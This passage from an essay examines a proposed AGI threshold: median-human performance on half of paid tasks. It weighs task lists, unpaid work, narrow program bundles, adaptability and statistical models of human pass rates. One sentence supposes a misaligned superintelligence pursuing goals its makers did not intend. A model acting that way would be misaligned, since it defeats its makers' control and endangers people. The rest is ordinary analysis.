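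The main drawback is that the list gets out of date. It gives no weight to new kinds of work, so by 2060 a system could do half of the 2020 list but very little of what people then do for a living. Davidson accepts that AI might automate 20% of 2020's cognitive tasks by methods that are nowhere near enough to automate the rest. If this took many decades, he says, it might feel like "progress as normal".

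A list of tasks is specific to a place as well as a date. Togelius imagines taking a large language model to the distant past with a computer and a big battery. It could give advice, but it could not sow the fields, milk the cows or build a boat, and such an economy can support only a few advisers. The difference is smaller today, but a list for a country where most people farm would still give much less weight to office work than a US list does.

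Davidson mentions other weaknesses that would also affect the median-half threshold:

- His model assumes that AI will do the tasks more cheaply than humans. The formula for the threshold has no price in it, so a system that matches the median bookkeeper at ten times the cost would still pass.
- Whether AI can do one task may depend on whether someone has already automated the tasks around it. Software can process invoices much more easily if they arrive in digital form, for instance, so a score for each task in isolation can be misleading.
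- It is hard to measure in practice what percentage of tasks AI can do.

Published estimates illustrate the last problem. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018, and the median answer was that it was already feasible to automate 21.5% of all the tasks that humans do for pay. Five years later, Davidson estimated that AI could readily automate less than 1% of cognitive tasks. He inferred this from estimates of the size of the AI market, which ranged from only $10 billion to $100 billion. His figure is lower because he used a stricter standard than the survey, which asked only what was feasible. By "readily", he means that organisations would find it profitable to make the necessary changes and could do so within a year.

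O*NET's task list does not describe every occupation as of the same date, because its staff update only some occupations at a time. Release 30.0 updated the task ratings for 78 occupations and added or updated emerging tasks for 30. Release 29.3 identified new tasks involving drones in 55 occupations, partly with AI. An earlier version of *Task Statements* has 18,796 entries, 42 fewer than release 31.0. These changes are small, but they add up over the decades a forecast may cover, so anyone who uses a fixed list should say which release it comes from.

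### Market value as a yardstick

A parent who looks after a child at home does much the same work as a nanny, but only the nanny's work has any weight when tasks are weighted by wages or paid hours. The parent's work is also missing from lists of paid occupations.

Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart object that OpenAI's definition makes the moral and political assumption that work outside the market is less valuable. They contrast it with DeepMind's scheme, which recommends choosing tasks that reflect what people value beyond economics, even if these are harder to measure. In a later paper, *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues add that definitions like OpenAI's reduce complicated social and scientific questions to economic metrics. They cite these definitions as an example of a goal that researchers adopt because of incentives,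 without enough scientific or social reason.

Counting unpaid work could change whether a system qualifies as AGI. In an invented example, people do 50 hours of unpaid work for every 100 hours of paid work, and a system can do 60 of the paid hours and none of the unpaid ones. The system passes the 50% threshold if only paid work counts, since it can do 60% of those hours, but it fails if unpaid work is included, since it can do only 60 of the 150 total hours, or 40%.

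A defender of the threshold could reply that it measures what AI can do in the paid economy, not what unpaid work is worth. Statistical offices also already collect data on wages and paid hours, whereas people who disagree about values would have to negotiate any other weights. This reply is compatible with much of the criticism. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues wrote in 2024 that they regard value-laden assumptions as choices about which people can legitimately disagree, not as flaws. The complaint in the 2025 paper is mainly about what researchers should aim for, and someone can use the threshold to track AI without wanting anyone to build a system that meets it.

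The reply is less convincing if people then call the result "general" intelligence without mentioning the paid economy. Defenders could also add unpaid work to the list, weighting it by either the hours people spend on it or the cost of hiring someone to do it. Hours would give care a large weight, but hiring costs would give it a smaller one wherever carers earn low wages, so the market would still influence the result.

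### One half compared with 20%, 90% and 95%

Ordinary language gives some support to one half, since the "most" in OpenAI's charter begins just above it.

Davidson provides another reason, although he was choosing a starting point for his forecast, not defining AGI. He rejected 5% as too low because AI could reach it with a few isolated successes, such as automating driving. He rejected 50% as too high because AI might already be having a roughly transformative impact by then, and settled on 20%, which he called fairly arbitrary. His reason for rejecting 50% supports choosing it if "AGI" is meant to mark the point at which AI transforms the economy. He estimates that AI able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks could add about $10 trillion a year to world GDP, since GDP is about $100 trillion and half of it goes to labour. The same arithmetic gives $25 trillion for 50%.

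A required share of 90% or 95% is closer to what many people mean by "general", since a system that cannot do half of all work has obvious gaps. In some cases it also makes the verdict less sensitive to the choice of weights. The desk-work system from the 100-task example scores 60% by count, 25% by hours and 40% by wages. It passes on all three measures if the required share is 20% and fails on all three if it is 90% or 95%, but at 50% it passes only by count. The verdict at 50% will often depend on the weights for systems that can do a moderate amount of the economy's work, which are the ones people are most likely to argue about.

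The longer AI takes to get from one share of tasks to a higher one, the more the choice of threshold affects the date of AGI. The median forecasts in a survey by Gruetzemacher and colleagues were that automating 40% of paid tasks would be feasible by 2023 and 60% by 2028. A straight line between these forecasts reaches 50% around 2026. The same respondents gave a 50% chance that AI could automate 90% of tasks by 2043 and 99% by 2068. On these forecasts, raising the threshold from half to 90% delays AGI by about 17 years, and raising it to 99% delays it by about 42.

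The evidence from Zhang and colleagues is less clear. Their 289 new respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do more than 90% of tasks by 2060. A separate group of 49 researchers, who had answered an earlier survey, gave the same chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2076. The stricter standard's date was 16 years later, as expected. But when a larger group answered the question about every task in 2016, the result was 2058, two years earlier than the 2019 result for the easier standard. Researchers may not pay much attention to the exact share of tasks when they answer.

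Davidson expects a much faster transition. He gives a 50% chance that AI will go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks to all of them in three years or less. If so, setting the threshold for AGI at 20%, half or 95% of tasks would change its date by less than three years. He also gives a 10% chance that the transition will take more than 20 years. In that case, a system could meet the median-half threshold a decade or more before it could do nearly everything.

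## The argument that the threshold is workable

The case for the median-half threshold has four premises:

1. Ordinary people are general intelligences, so a definition of AGI that excludes them is wrong.
2. An average person can do about an average range of work after training.
3. Competence over many kinds of work is good evidence of generality.
4. Anyone can check the threshold by observing performance, and AI will reach it early enough for it to serve as a warning.

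The premises about people are meant to show that the threshold is not too high. The premise about competence is meant to answer the objection that it is too low because a system might do half of all paid work without being general. Some people who support one premise would reject another.

### Whether ordinary people are general intelligences

The LessWrong post *If your AGI definition excludes most humans, it sucks* objects to definitions that require AI to do anything that any human can do. Because people vary so much, a system would have to match Einstein at physics and the best person in every other field. No human would qualify, even though the definition sounds like it describes normal human ability. The author thinks such definitions mislead the public, because writers present AGI as the point where machines reach human level, then call it distant because current models fall short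 of a standard that almost no human meets either.

The author suggests a ladder of five terms, in which ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.

| Term | What the system can do |
|---|---|
| Baby AGI | Solve new problems at a level well within the human range, though perhaps below average |
| Weak AGI | Reason as well as people do, perhaps without long-term memory, perception or the ability to keep learning while in use |
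| Strong AGI | Do everything the average person can do on a computer |
| Weak ASI | Match the best humans |
| Strong ASI | Far exceed the best humans |

Only strong ASI is superintelligence in the usual sense of greatly exceeding the best humans. The author thought baby AGI already existed, starting with GPT-4 or, slightly more likely, one of the early models that reason step by step before answering.

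The median-half threshold is not on this ladder, so someone could agree with the whole post and still reject the threshold. Strong AGI requires everything an average person can do on a computer, and weak AGI requires human-level reasoning. Neither definition refers to half of paid tasks. A system could meet the threshold without being strong AGI if it did half of the paid tasks well but failed at simple computer tasks that nearly everyone can do. A strong AGI could also fail the threshold, because it might program only as well as the average person, which is far below the practitioner median, and it need not do any physical work.

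The premise also rules out only thresholds that ordinary people cannot meet. A threshold of 20% of economically valuable tasks might satisfy it as well as a threshold of half, and so might a reasoning test that includes no paid work.

In February 2026, *Nature* published a comment with a similar starting point, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, whose fields include philosophy, linguistics and computer science. They argue that by reasonable standards, current large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, are already generally intelligent. According to Johnson's article for the University of California, they think general intelligence does not require perfection, since few people have perfect knowledge even of their own speciality, or universality, since no individual can do every cognitive task.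 It also doesn't have to work like a human brain or exceed human ability. Chen concludes that insofar as individual humans have general intelligence, current LLMs do too.

Chen and colleagues assume that humans have general intelligence. Kenny Easwaran considers this the important step in his comment on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a report on their piece at the philosophy site Daily Nous. He quotes a passage in which they call the view that general intelligence does not exist, even in humans, coherent but too disconnected from most discussion of AI to pursue. They also think that Alan Turing would have shared their assumption. Easwaran is not convinced, because Turing's clear idea of universality was about computation, and in his paper on the Turing test he asks whether machines can think and hardly mentions intelligence.

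In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including the deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun, defend much the same view that Chen and colleagues set aside. They say that people who call humans general may mean that an average educated person can do many kinds of task, or that humans can specialise in any task, from medicine to plumbing. They find both claims circular, because both define generality by what humans can do and then treat humans as the model of it. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player of all time. He is good compared with other people, but it is not particularly difficult to write a program that plays much better. Like *The Relativity of AGI*, the paper concludes that people are specialists, and it adds that they feel general because they cannot see their own blind spots.

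Goldfeder and colleagues report an objection from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk, who say that the argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, the ability to act intelligently in every computable environment. Hassabis and Musk hold that the brain is general because it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny share of possible problems.

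A comparison with other animals gives a more convincing answer. The article *general intelligence* grants that people cannot do some things, such as reversing a strong cryptographic hash (a function that scrambles data so that nobody can recover it). But it says that concluding from this that people's ability to learn far more domains than chimpanzees is unremarkable would be a fallacy. On this view, generality comes in degrees, and people have an unusual amount of it. That claim is enough for supporters of the threshold, as long as "AGI" means that degree of generality.

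Comparing AI with ordinary people might also be unfair because AI has far more data, memory and energy than any person. A reader of Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), a discussion of the *Nature* piece, raises this objection and would expect a human with those resources to do at least as well. The reader suggests comparing machines with humans who make the same demands on energy and space, and likens the usual comparison to firing a projectile from a huge cannon, comparing its path with a bird's, and announcing that we have achieved flight. The median-half formula ignores these resources, just as it ignores cost. Ignoring them is reasonable for judging what work a system can do, but less so for judging how intelligent it is.

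Applying the formula to ordinary people also requires assuming that an average person can do about an average range of work after training. The main objection to the threshold is that if this assumption is false, it excludes the people it is supposed to include.

### Breadth and the ability to learn

Some writers equate generality with breadth. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), a philosophy paper, describes general intelligence as the ability to achieve a broad range of goals in a broad range of environments, rather than as one unified capacity. It predicts that AI will combine superhuman and subhuman abilities, sometimes within a single domain. If this account is right, a system that does half of all paid work at the median level has a good claim to be general, even if it makes strange mistakes elsewhere.

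Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, has a different idea of generality. According to a commenter on the LessWrong post, he thinks a general system must be able to work out how to do something unfamiliar, and that a large stock of existing skills is not enough. The post's author agreed, but complained that Byrnes demands this ability at the level of a human genius.

François Chollet, the researcher who created the ARC puzzles, defined intelligence in 2019 as a measure of "skill-acquisition efficiency", in a passage that Goldfeder and colleagues quote. His definition takes account of:

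- priors, or what the system knew before it started learning;
- experience, or how much practice it had;
- generalization difficulty, or how far the new task differs from what it practised.

Suppose two systems both translate as well as the median translator, but one learned from a billion translated sentences and the other from a thousand. If they had the same prior knowledge, the second would be more intelligent by Chollet's definition. Under the median-half formula, both score 1 for the task.

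It's hard to compare how much experience a person and a machine have had. A teenager can learn to drive in a few dozen hours, whereas developers train self-driving systems for years on billions of miles of data. Byrnes accepts that this comparison is unfair, because the teenager also has life experience. Anyone measuring Chollet's "experience" has to decide whether the teenager's earlier years count as practice.

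Chen and colleagues deny that slow learning means less intelligence. They say a chess master who took ten years to reach that level is just as good a player as one who took a year. Elisa Freschi, who quotes this passage on Daily Nous, replies that infants learn a language from so little that they must be recognising patterns, while an LLM depends on the sheer amount of data. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, says in Musser's Scientific American article *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that a truly intelligent system should not have to read the entire internet, and would read far less than people do and learn much better.

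The chess masters example works as long as the job is chess. But an employer who wanted someone to learn a new game by next spring would choose the player who took one year. The median-half threshold covers only tasks already on the list, so it can't distinguish between the two players.

A wide range of skills is good evidence that a person can learn, because someone who can keep accounts, weld and nurse must have learned all three. The same inference has often failed for machines. *Beyond the Turing Test* gives the examples of chess and telling jokes, which people believed required intelligence until computer systems that were clearly not generally intelligent could do them. The LessWrong commenter who suggested a month of training for the median human describes a similar surprise with GPT models. People had expected any system with such broad abilities to do everything else that humans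 do on a computer, but GPT could analyse differential equations better than most people with a maths degree and still could not cite a reference correctly. The post's author replied that the example was no longer quite fair, although even the best systems of the time did not cite references reliably.

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, thinks AGI arrived with the first large language models. According to Musser, he sees generality and level of intelligence as separate dimensions. The first large language models were general even though they were barely articulate, unlike pocket calculators, which are superhuman but narrow. Developers trained the models only to predict the next word, but predicting it requires considerable knowledge of the world as well as grammar. Agüera y Arcas says the set of things one could ask a model to do then "becomes open-ended". The writer Robin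 Sloan, whom Willison (2026) quotes, also thinks "general" is the key word, and contrasts language models with systems such as AlphaGo and AlphaFold, each trained for one purpose.

The median-half formula combines these two dimensions in a single score. A system at the 30th percentile on every task scores zero, because it never reaches the median. A system at the 50th percentile on half the tasks and useless at the rest scores one half and passes. If Agüera y Arcas is right, the system that fails is the more general of the two. This is consistent with the premise that broad competence is evidence of generality, because a system can be general without being competent. But it means that a system may become general before it meets the threshold.

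### A thousand narrow programs

A system could also meet the threshold without being general at all. MIRI's Kludge AI was a bundle of narrow programs, and such a bundle could pass. Suppose the list has 2,000 tasks of equal weight. A company writes 1,000 programs, each of which does a different task as well as the median human and can do nothing else, and adds a menu that opens the right program for each request. The bundle does exactly half of the tasks, so it passes.

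The next year, the compilers add a kind of work that did not exist before. The bundle's share falls to 1,000/2,001, just under half, so it misses the threshold until someone writes another program. An ordinary worker might learn the new task in a week.

Chen and colleagues start from a definition that requires a system to be able to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. In a comment on Daily Nous, Tim Maudlin argues against this definition with a more extreme example, a look-up table large enough to contain a suitable answer to anything a person might type. The table would pass any test at a keyboard, but no one would call it intelligent. It might have to be larger than the visible universe, but Maudlin says this does not matter, because the example shows that good output does not prove intelligence.

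Supporters of the threshold can accept this, since they claim only that broad competence is good evidence. How good it is depends on how likely a narrow system would be to pass. As an invented example, suppose a tester thinks that a new system is equally likely to be general or narrow, that a general system has an 80% chance of passing, and that a narrow one has a 5% chance. If the system passes, then

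> P(general | pass) = (0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.5) ≈ 0.94

If the builders have seen the list and prepared for it, a narrow system's chance of passing might rise to 50%, and the same calculation gives 0.62.

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus say in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that, as the financial stakes have grown, developers have more often trained systems on the benchmarks themselves or on artificial data that closely resembles them. A public list such as O*NET's would give developers thousands of tasks to prepare for.

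The simplest way to exclude the bundle is to require one system to do all the tasks, but it is hard to say what counts as one system. A reader of Leiter Reports sees no natural boundary between GPT-4 and GPT-5, or between two people's conversations with the same model, and thinks people draw these lines for their own convenience. Real AI systems are also made of parts that they call on as needed, and a bundle with a menu is a cruder version of this. Goldfeder and colleagues describe models that send each query to a specialised subset of their parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. According to Musser, LLMs can also call on other computational modules where they are weak.

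A tester could instead check whether the parts share what they learn. A person who learns bookkeeping will probably get better at checking invoices too, but improving the bundle's bookkeeping program does nothing for the other 999 programs. This test would address MIRI's complaint that the Kludge AI could not necessarily transfer what it had learned, but it would turn the requirement for one system into a requirement that the system be able to learn.

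In the 2005 paper that introduced the employment test, Nilsson argued against automating jobs with special-purpose systems, and for "general-purpose, educable systems" that people could teach to do any of the thousands of jobs that humans do. The threshold could require a system to be teachable if testers chose some of the tasks after the builders had finished it, such as the new tasks that O*NET's staff identify from time to time. Testers could give the system the instructions and practice that a new employee would get, and then see whether it reached the median. The bundle of special-purpose systems would almost certainly fail on every new task.

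This makes the threshold better evidence of generality but harder to use. The result would depend on how much teaching the testers allowed, as it does with the trained-newcomer median. A list of new tasks would also cover only a small part of the economy. Testers would probably need both the full list, to measure breadth, and a smaller set of new tasks, to check that the system had not just memorised the old ones.

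### Speed of adaptation in place of a task list

Goldfeder and colleagues would drop both the task list and the word "general". They say a useful definition must set an achievable goal, be internally consistent, and provide a clear way to measure progress. In their view, the definition in OpenAI's charter fails the last two conditions. It is inconsistent because a definition limited to economically valuable tasks is not general, and it provides no clear way to measure progress because testers would have to use an ever-growing set of tasks.

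The charge of inconsistency applies equally to the median-half threshold, although its supporters could avoid it by calling the threshold something other than AGI. They could also avoid the charge that the set of tasks keeps growing by fixing the list at a particular date, but the list would then become outdated.

As a replacement, Goldfeder and colleagues propose "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which can learn to exceed humans at any task humans can do and can also learn useful tasks that humans cannot. They would measure it by how quickly a system acquires new skills.

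They think AI should specialise, partly because of the "no free lunch" theorem, a mathematical result that no single learning algorithm works best for every problem. Builders also have limited energy and computing power, and usually get further by concentrating on fewer tasks. Their main example is AlphaFold, a system designed specifically to predict the structure of proteins. They expect that a system asked both to predict protein structures and to fold laundry would do worse on proteins than a specialist, unless it had specialised parts inside it. They accept combining specialists into larger systems, so they would object to the thousand programs only because the bundle cannot learn.

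Their measure captures what Byrnes and Chollet care about, but someone would still have to choose which new tasks to use, how well a system must do them and how much each counts. Goldfeder and colleagues say they have not precisely defined which tasks are useful. They mention economic value and agreement within society as possible standards, but leave the choice to others. Anyone who chose economic value would face the same questions about hours, wages and unpaid work as a user of the median-half threshold.

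Goldfeder and colleagues' standard is also far more demanding. It requires a system to exceed humans, so one that could learn any job in a week, but only to the median level, would not qualify. They present the standard as a goal for researchers, and it makes sense as one, but it would be a poor indicator of when AI begins to match ordinary workers.

### Good performance by unfamiliar means

Chen and colleagues defend competence as evidence of general intelligence without using a task list. They say that when we judge other people, we do not look inside their heads to check that they understand. We infer it from their behaviour, conversation and problem-solving, and become more confident as the evidence accumulates. Johnson describes three levels of evidence in their comment:

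- The Turing-test level requires basic literacy and adequate conversation.
- The expert level requires gold-medal performance at olympiads, PhD-level problem-solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
- The superhuman level requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs.

Chen and colleagues say that the best LLMs have reached the Turing-test and expert levels. Johnson also mentions a March 2025 study by other UC San Diego researchers, in which judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, much more often than they did the actual humans.

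Chen and colleagues think that any exact threshold is "inevitably arbitrary", and that we can recognise clear cases without one. They also think industry leaders have confused the question by demanding profitability, which may result from general intelligence but does not define it. They could therefore accept broad competence on the task list as evidence of generality, but reject the cut-off at one half and the restriction to paid work.

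Several critics replied that performance is the wrong evidence. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, traces the argument to functionalism, a theory of mind in which behavior is what matters. Quattrociocchi and colleagues, in a short response in *Nature* and a longer version online, say that AGI originally meant flexible competence in new situations. They object to redefining it in economic terms, as the ability to do a large share of useful human work, which is what a task-share definition does. *AGI has NOT been achieved* (2026) repeats a summary by Capraro, who adds that benchmark performance is different from the ability to handle novelty.

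One of their examples is a 1964 experiment in which psychologists trained pigeons to distinguish photographs with people in them from photographs without. The pigeons could then sort pictures they had never seen, but this does not show that they could reason flexibly about anything else. Another example is a study of how people and LLMs rate the reliability of news sources. The models often reached the same verdicts as people, but used different criteria. When the evidence was thin or mixed, people often lowered their confidence or withheld judgement, while the models tended to give confident answers.

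The news study is a stronger argument against narrow tests than against judging systems by their performance. If overconfidence makes a system do worse on difficult cases, a test with enough of them will reveal the problem, and the system will fall below the median on that task. A tester who used only easy cases would miss it. The task list is therefore good evidence only if it includes work with missing information and mistakes in the instructions, which people deal with all the time at work.

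Quattrociocchi and colleagues also cite economic studies from 2023 to 2025. Some found that the best systems could reliably perform only a small fraction of the tasks in typical occupations. Another estimated that AI automation would raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. This evidence concerns older systems, and it does not count against a task-share definition, because a system that can do only a small fraction of the work would fail the median-half threshold.

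No performance test could meet the standard for AGI that Vannacci (2026) sets in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*. He argues that humans and LLMs are not comparable black boxes. Our concept of intelligence comes from humans, and we have no explanation for what people do other than intelligence. We do have another explanation for what LLMs do, he argues, because engineers built them to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) and know the principles on which they work. He says that establishing AGI would require showing that this mechanism cannot fully account for a system's behaviour.

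Bergen disputes how much we know. Johnson quotes him as saying that people have built highly capable systems without understanding why they succeeded, and that we have no detailed account of how the abilities emerged. Vannacci's condition also has the odd consequence that engineers who understood their system completely could never show that it was intelligent, however much it could do, because everything a machine does has some mechanism behind it.

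Maudlin's version of the objection avoids this problem. He says that we can recognise fruit in a shop at a glance, but we would have to look more carefully if we knew that many people had worked hard to make things that only look like fruit. Similarly, a conversation is good evidence that a person is intelligent, because we know roughly how people come to be able to talk, but it is weaker evidence about a machine that engineers built to produce such conversations. The point is reasonable, and it applies to the example in which builders prepare a system for a published list. It is a reason to want more varied tests before calling a machine general, although Maudlin would not accept any amount of good output as enough.

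How much these replies matter depends on how someone wants to use the word "AGI". *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog reply to Chen and colleagues, calls human-level intelligence a "complicated grab bag of abilities" and says that current AI therefore has it in one sense and lacks it in another. Someone who wants to know whether AI can keep accounts does not need to know whether it understands accounting, but the median-half threshold will be of little use to someone asking whether a machine has a mind like ours.

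### Observable performance and early warning

The remaining premise is that the threshold is practical because it avoids criteria such as consciousness. Google DeepMind's scheme of AGI levels also leaves these out, because scientists have not agreed on how to test machines for them. People who disagree about whether an LLM understands anything might still agree that it keeps accounts as well as the median bookkeeper. Such agreement is valuable when a commitment depends on AGI, like OpenAI's promise to stop competing with another project that comes close to building it.

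The test would still take a lot of work, because testers would have to measure both the human median and the system's performance on each task, and O*NET lists 18,838 tasks. Testing a random sample would take less work but be less precise. If every task has equal weight and the true share is near one half, a sample of 400 tasks gives a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. A system that passed 52% of the sample might therefore pass between 47% and 57% of the full list. Reducing the margin to 1 point would take about 6,400 tasks. Testers could recognise a system well above or below the threshold with a few hundred tasks, but could not easily say in which month a gradually improving system crossed it.

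The LessWrong post gives the best-developed argument for using a low bar as a warning. Its author says that if "AGI" refers only to something like the best human at everything, people can treat it as distant and forget how close AI is to abilities that would have a large effect. Lower milestones draw attention to how quickly AI is improving. The author expects catastrophe only from a misaligned ASI (one that pursues goals its makers did not intend), weak or strong, so a lower milestone would come before the danger. One commenter objected that a definition that includes most humans is useless for this purpose, because the dangers people associate with AGI come from abilities most humans lack.

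How much warning the threshold gives depends on how fast AI improves after reaching it. Ben Goertzel, one of the researchers who made the term AGI popular, tells Musser that "the human level is an arbitrary point", and there is no reason to expect progress to pause there. If AI goes from 20% of cognitive tasks to all of them within three years, as Davidson thinks it may, the threshold would give less than three years' warning, because AI would reach half of the tasks partway through that period. The months testers spent measuring the system would shorten the warning further. On Davidson's slowest forecasts, governments and employers could have a decade or more to respond.

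Some dangers could arrive years before any system does half of all paid work at the median level. A system that was extremely good at breaking into computer networks, but could do little else, could do serious damage. It would still score close to zero, because that work makes up a tiny part of the economy however it is weighted.

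## The objection that few humans would pass

The claim that an average person can do an average range of work appears in a LessWrong post about definitions of AGI. The post recounts a conversation with Viliam Lisý, a professor the author met at a conference in Prague. The author calls the account fictionalised, and admits to forgetting how the conversation went and making up most of the details. For a time, the author thought it had been with another professor, Dušan Nešić. The arguments are worth examining, but it would be unfair to hold either professor to them.

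### Half of all jobs

In the story, the author asks for a test for AGI. If a system fails, it should be at least likely that it is not an AGI, and if it passes, a sceptic should have to agree that it is. The professor answers that an AI is definitely an AGI if it can replace more than half of all the jobs humans can currently do. He says an average human can do an average number of jobs after a finite period of training, and an AGI should be no different.

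The author replies that this test excludes too much. Nobody has ever been able to do more than half of all jobs, let alone do them better than the average worker in each. An AI that passed would have abilities beyond those of any human, so the test would count only superintelligent AGI and exclude human-level AGI. The author thinks the professor has confused human-level AGI with superintelligent AGI.

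Some of this disagreement disappears if passing the test only has to be sufficient for general intelligence, not necessary. A medical licence is good proof that someone can read, although most people who can read don't have one. Similarly, doing half of all jobs could prove that a system is generally intelligent even if many generally intelligent beings can't do it. But a definition has to be necessary as well as sufficient. If AGI is defined as median performance on half of valuable tasks, then anything below this level is not generally intelligent, and the objection applies in full.

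One commenter on the post disagreed that the test was so hard. The commenter was fairly confident they could do more than half of human jobs, given about three weeks of training for each and an understanding of all human languages, although "obviously not in parallel". Many jobs, such as cashier, administrative and assembly-line work, are not very hard to learn. The commenter thought many other readers of the forum could do the same.

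Another commenter replied that this depends on how one counts jobs. It is probably true of the jobs that half of all people have, but probably false of half of the distinct jobs in an official classification. Suppose 1,000 people work in 100 occupations, with 600 of them in ten occupations that are easy to learn and 400 in the other 90. Someone who could learn only the ten easy ones could do 60% of workers' jobs but only 10% of the occupations. That person would pass if jobs count by the number of people in them, but fail if each occupation counts once.

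The commenters also don't say how well the person has to do each job. A cashier with three weeks of training can serve customers, but is probably slower than the median cashier, who may have years of practice. Under the median-half formula, performance just below the median doesn't count. Whether people pass therefore depends mainly on which population is used to set the median.

### Passing against the whole population

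The formula can be applied to a person as easily as to a machine. Choose an adult at random, and let h(t) be 1 if that person is at or above the whole-population median on task t, and 0 otherwise. If nobody ties, the chance that h(t) is 1 is one half for every task, so the person's expected share is

> E[Σ w(t) · h(t)] = Σ w(t) · ½ = ½

This is true for any weights. It is also true regardless of how abilities are correlated, because correlation between terms does not affect the average of their sum.

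An average share of one half does not guarantee that half of people pass. In a group of 100 people with 90 equally weighted tasks, ten people might be above the median at everything, while each of the other 90 people is above it on 40 tasks. Every task can then have 50 people above the median, but only the ten all-rounders pass, because everyone else is above it on only 44% of tasks. Conversely, if ten people are below the median at everything and each of the others is above it on 50 tasks, 90 people pass.

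Neither group is very realistic. If abilities are symmetrically distributed, every pattern of strengths and weaknesses is as common as its opposite. For each person with a share of 60%, another has 40%, so slightly more than half of people pass, because those with exactly 50% also pass.

Ties make passing even easier, because everyone scores at least the median on tasks where the median is zero. If such tasks make up 30% of the list, everyone needs only another 20 percentage points from the remaining 70 to reach half.

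The objection therefore fails if the bar is the median of the whole population, because at least half of people would probably pass, and perhaps nearly all.

### Raising the required share

Far fewer people pass if the required share is higher than one half. A simple statistical model shows how quickly the number falls. Suppose that a person's ability on task t is

> x(t) = √r · g + √(1 − r) · e(t)

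Here g is the person's general ability, which helps with every task, and e(t) is a separate aptitude for task t. These variables are independent, and each is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The number r, between 0 and 1, is then the correlation between performance on any two tasks. When r is high, people who are good at one task are usually good at the others.

The median on every task is 0. On a long list of equally weighted tasks, someone with general ability g is above the median on a share Φ(g · √(r/(1 − r))) of them, where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The fraction of people whose share is at least s is therefore

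> Φ(−√((1 − r)/r) · Φ⁻¹(s))

| Required share s | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 22% | 35% | 40% | 43% |
| 75% | 2.2% | 15% | 25% | 33% |
| 90% | 0.006% | 2.5% | 10% | 20% |
| 95% | Under 0.0001% | 0.6% | 5% | 14% |

When the required share s is one half, Φ⁻¹(s) is 0, so half of people pass however strongly performance is correlated across tasks. When the required share is 90%, the pass rate depends heavily on that correlation. If it is low, nearly everyone has mixed strengths and weaknesses, and hardly anyone is above the median on nine tasks out of ten.

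The correlation of 0.3 is only an illustration. The real correlation is certainly above zero for mental abilities. As Fourati (2025) notes in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, psychologists consistently find that people who do well in one broad ability tend to do well in others. The correlation is probably lower for trades, because someone who spends hours learning to weld has less time to learn accountancy.

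The LessWrong post calls for a definition that includes "the vast majority of humans". If that means 90% of them, the model with r = 0.3 implies that the definition should require about 20% of tasks, far below one half. Davidson chose the same figure as the starting point of his forecast, for reasons unrelated to how many people could reach it.

Raising the required percentile has a similar effect to raising the required share of tasks. If people had to reach the 90th percentile instead of the median on half of the tasks, only about 1% would pass, assuming a correlation of r = 0.3 between performance on different tasks.

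### Average pilots

A well-known study of American airmen shows how rarely people are average in every respect. Daniels (1952), in *The "Average Man"?*, used measurements that the US Air Force had made of 4,063 flying personnel. Out of about 130 measurements, he chose ten that were useful for designing clothes, and counted a man as "approximately average" on one if he was within about 0.3 standard deviations of the mean. This included roughly the middle 25% to 30% of the men on most measurements. (For neck size it included 42%, because Daniels rounded the limits to whole centimetres.)

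He then eliminated everyone who was not average, one measurement at a time.

| Measurement | Men still average on everything so far |
|---|---|
| Height | 1,055 |
| Chest circumference | 302 |
| Sleeve length | 143 |
| Crotch height | 73 |
| Torso circumference | 28 |
| Hip circumference | 12 |
| Neck circumference | 6 |
| Waist circumference | 3 |
| Thigh circumference | 2 |
| Crotch length | 0 |

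Daniels also checked 100 measurements of one of the two men who lasted until the final step. Only 62 were in the middle 40% of the population.

If the ten measurements had been independent, it would have taken around 350,000 men to find one who was average on all of them. Body measurements are correlated, so the men stayed within the average range for slightly more measurements than chance would predict, but none did so for all ten.

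*A contemporary investigation into anthropometric dimensions and applications for design* repeated the study with a slightly changed method, using one military and one civilian database. The results were broadly the same, but a few people did count as average on all ten measurements. The highest count was three, all men, in a military sample that combined men and women. No women in that sample still counted as average by the sixth measurement, so an average over a mixed group can describe one part of it much better than another.

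Daniels asked who was close to the average on all ten measurements, so a very tall man failed, as did a very short one. The median-half threshold requires only being at or above the median on at least half of the tasks, so being far above it does no harm. If the airmen's measurements were roughly symmetrically distributed, between 50% and 62% of the men would have been at or above average on at least five of the ten, although none passed Daniels's test.

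His result is better evidence against the idea that "the median human" is an actual person a company could hire as a co-worker. Someone with median ability at every task would be extremely rare. The result also shows why definitions that require a certain level at every task exclude so many people, since each added requirement rules out some of those who met all the earlier ones.

### Passing against professionals

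With the practitioner median, the objection is correct. On a list of 44 equally weighted occupations, someone who is at or above the median at every task in one occupation has a share of 1/44, or about 2.3%. Most workers would do worse, because a randomly chosen practitioner is above the median on only about half of the tasks in their own occupation, which gives an average share of about 1.1%.

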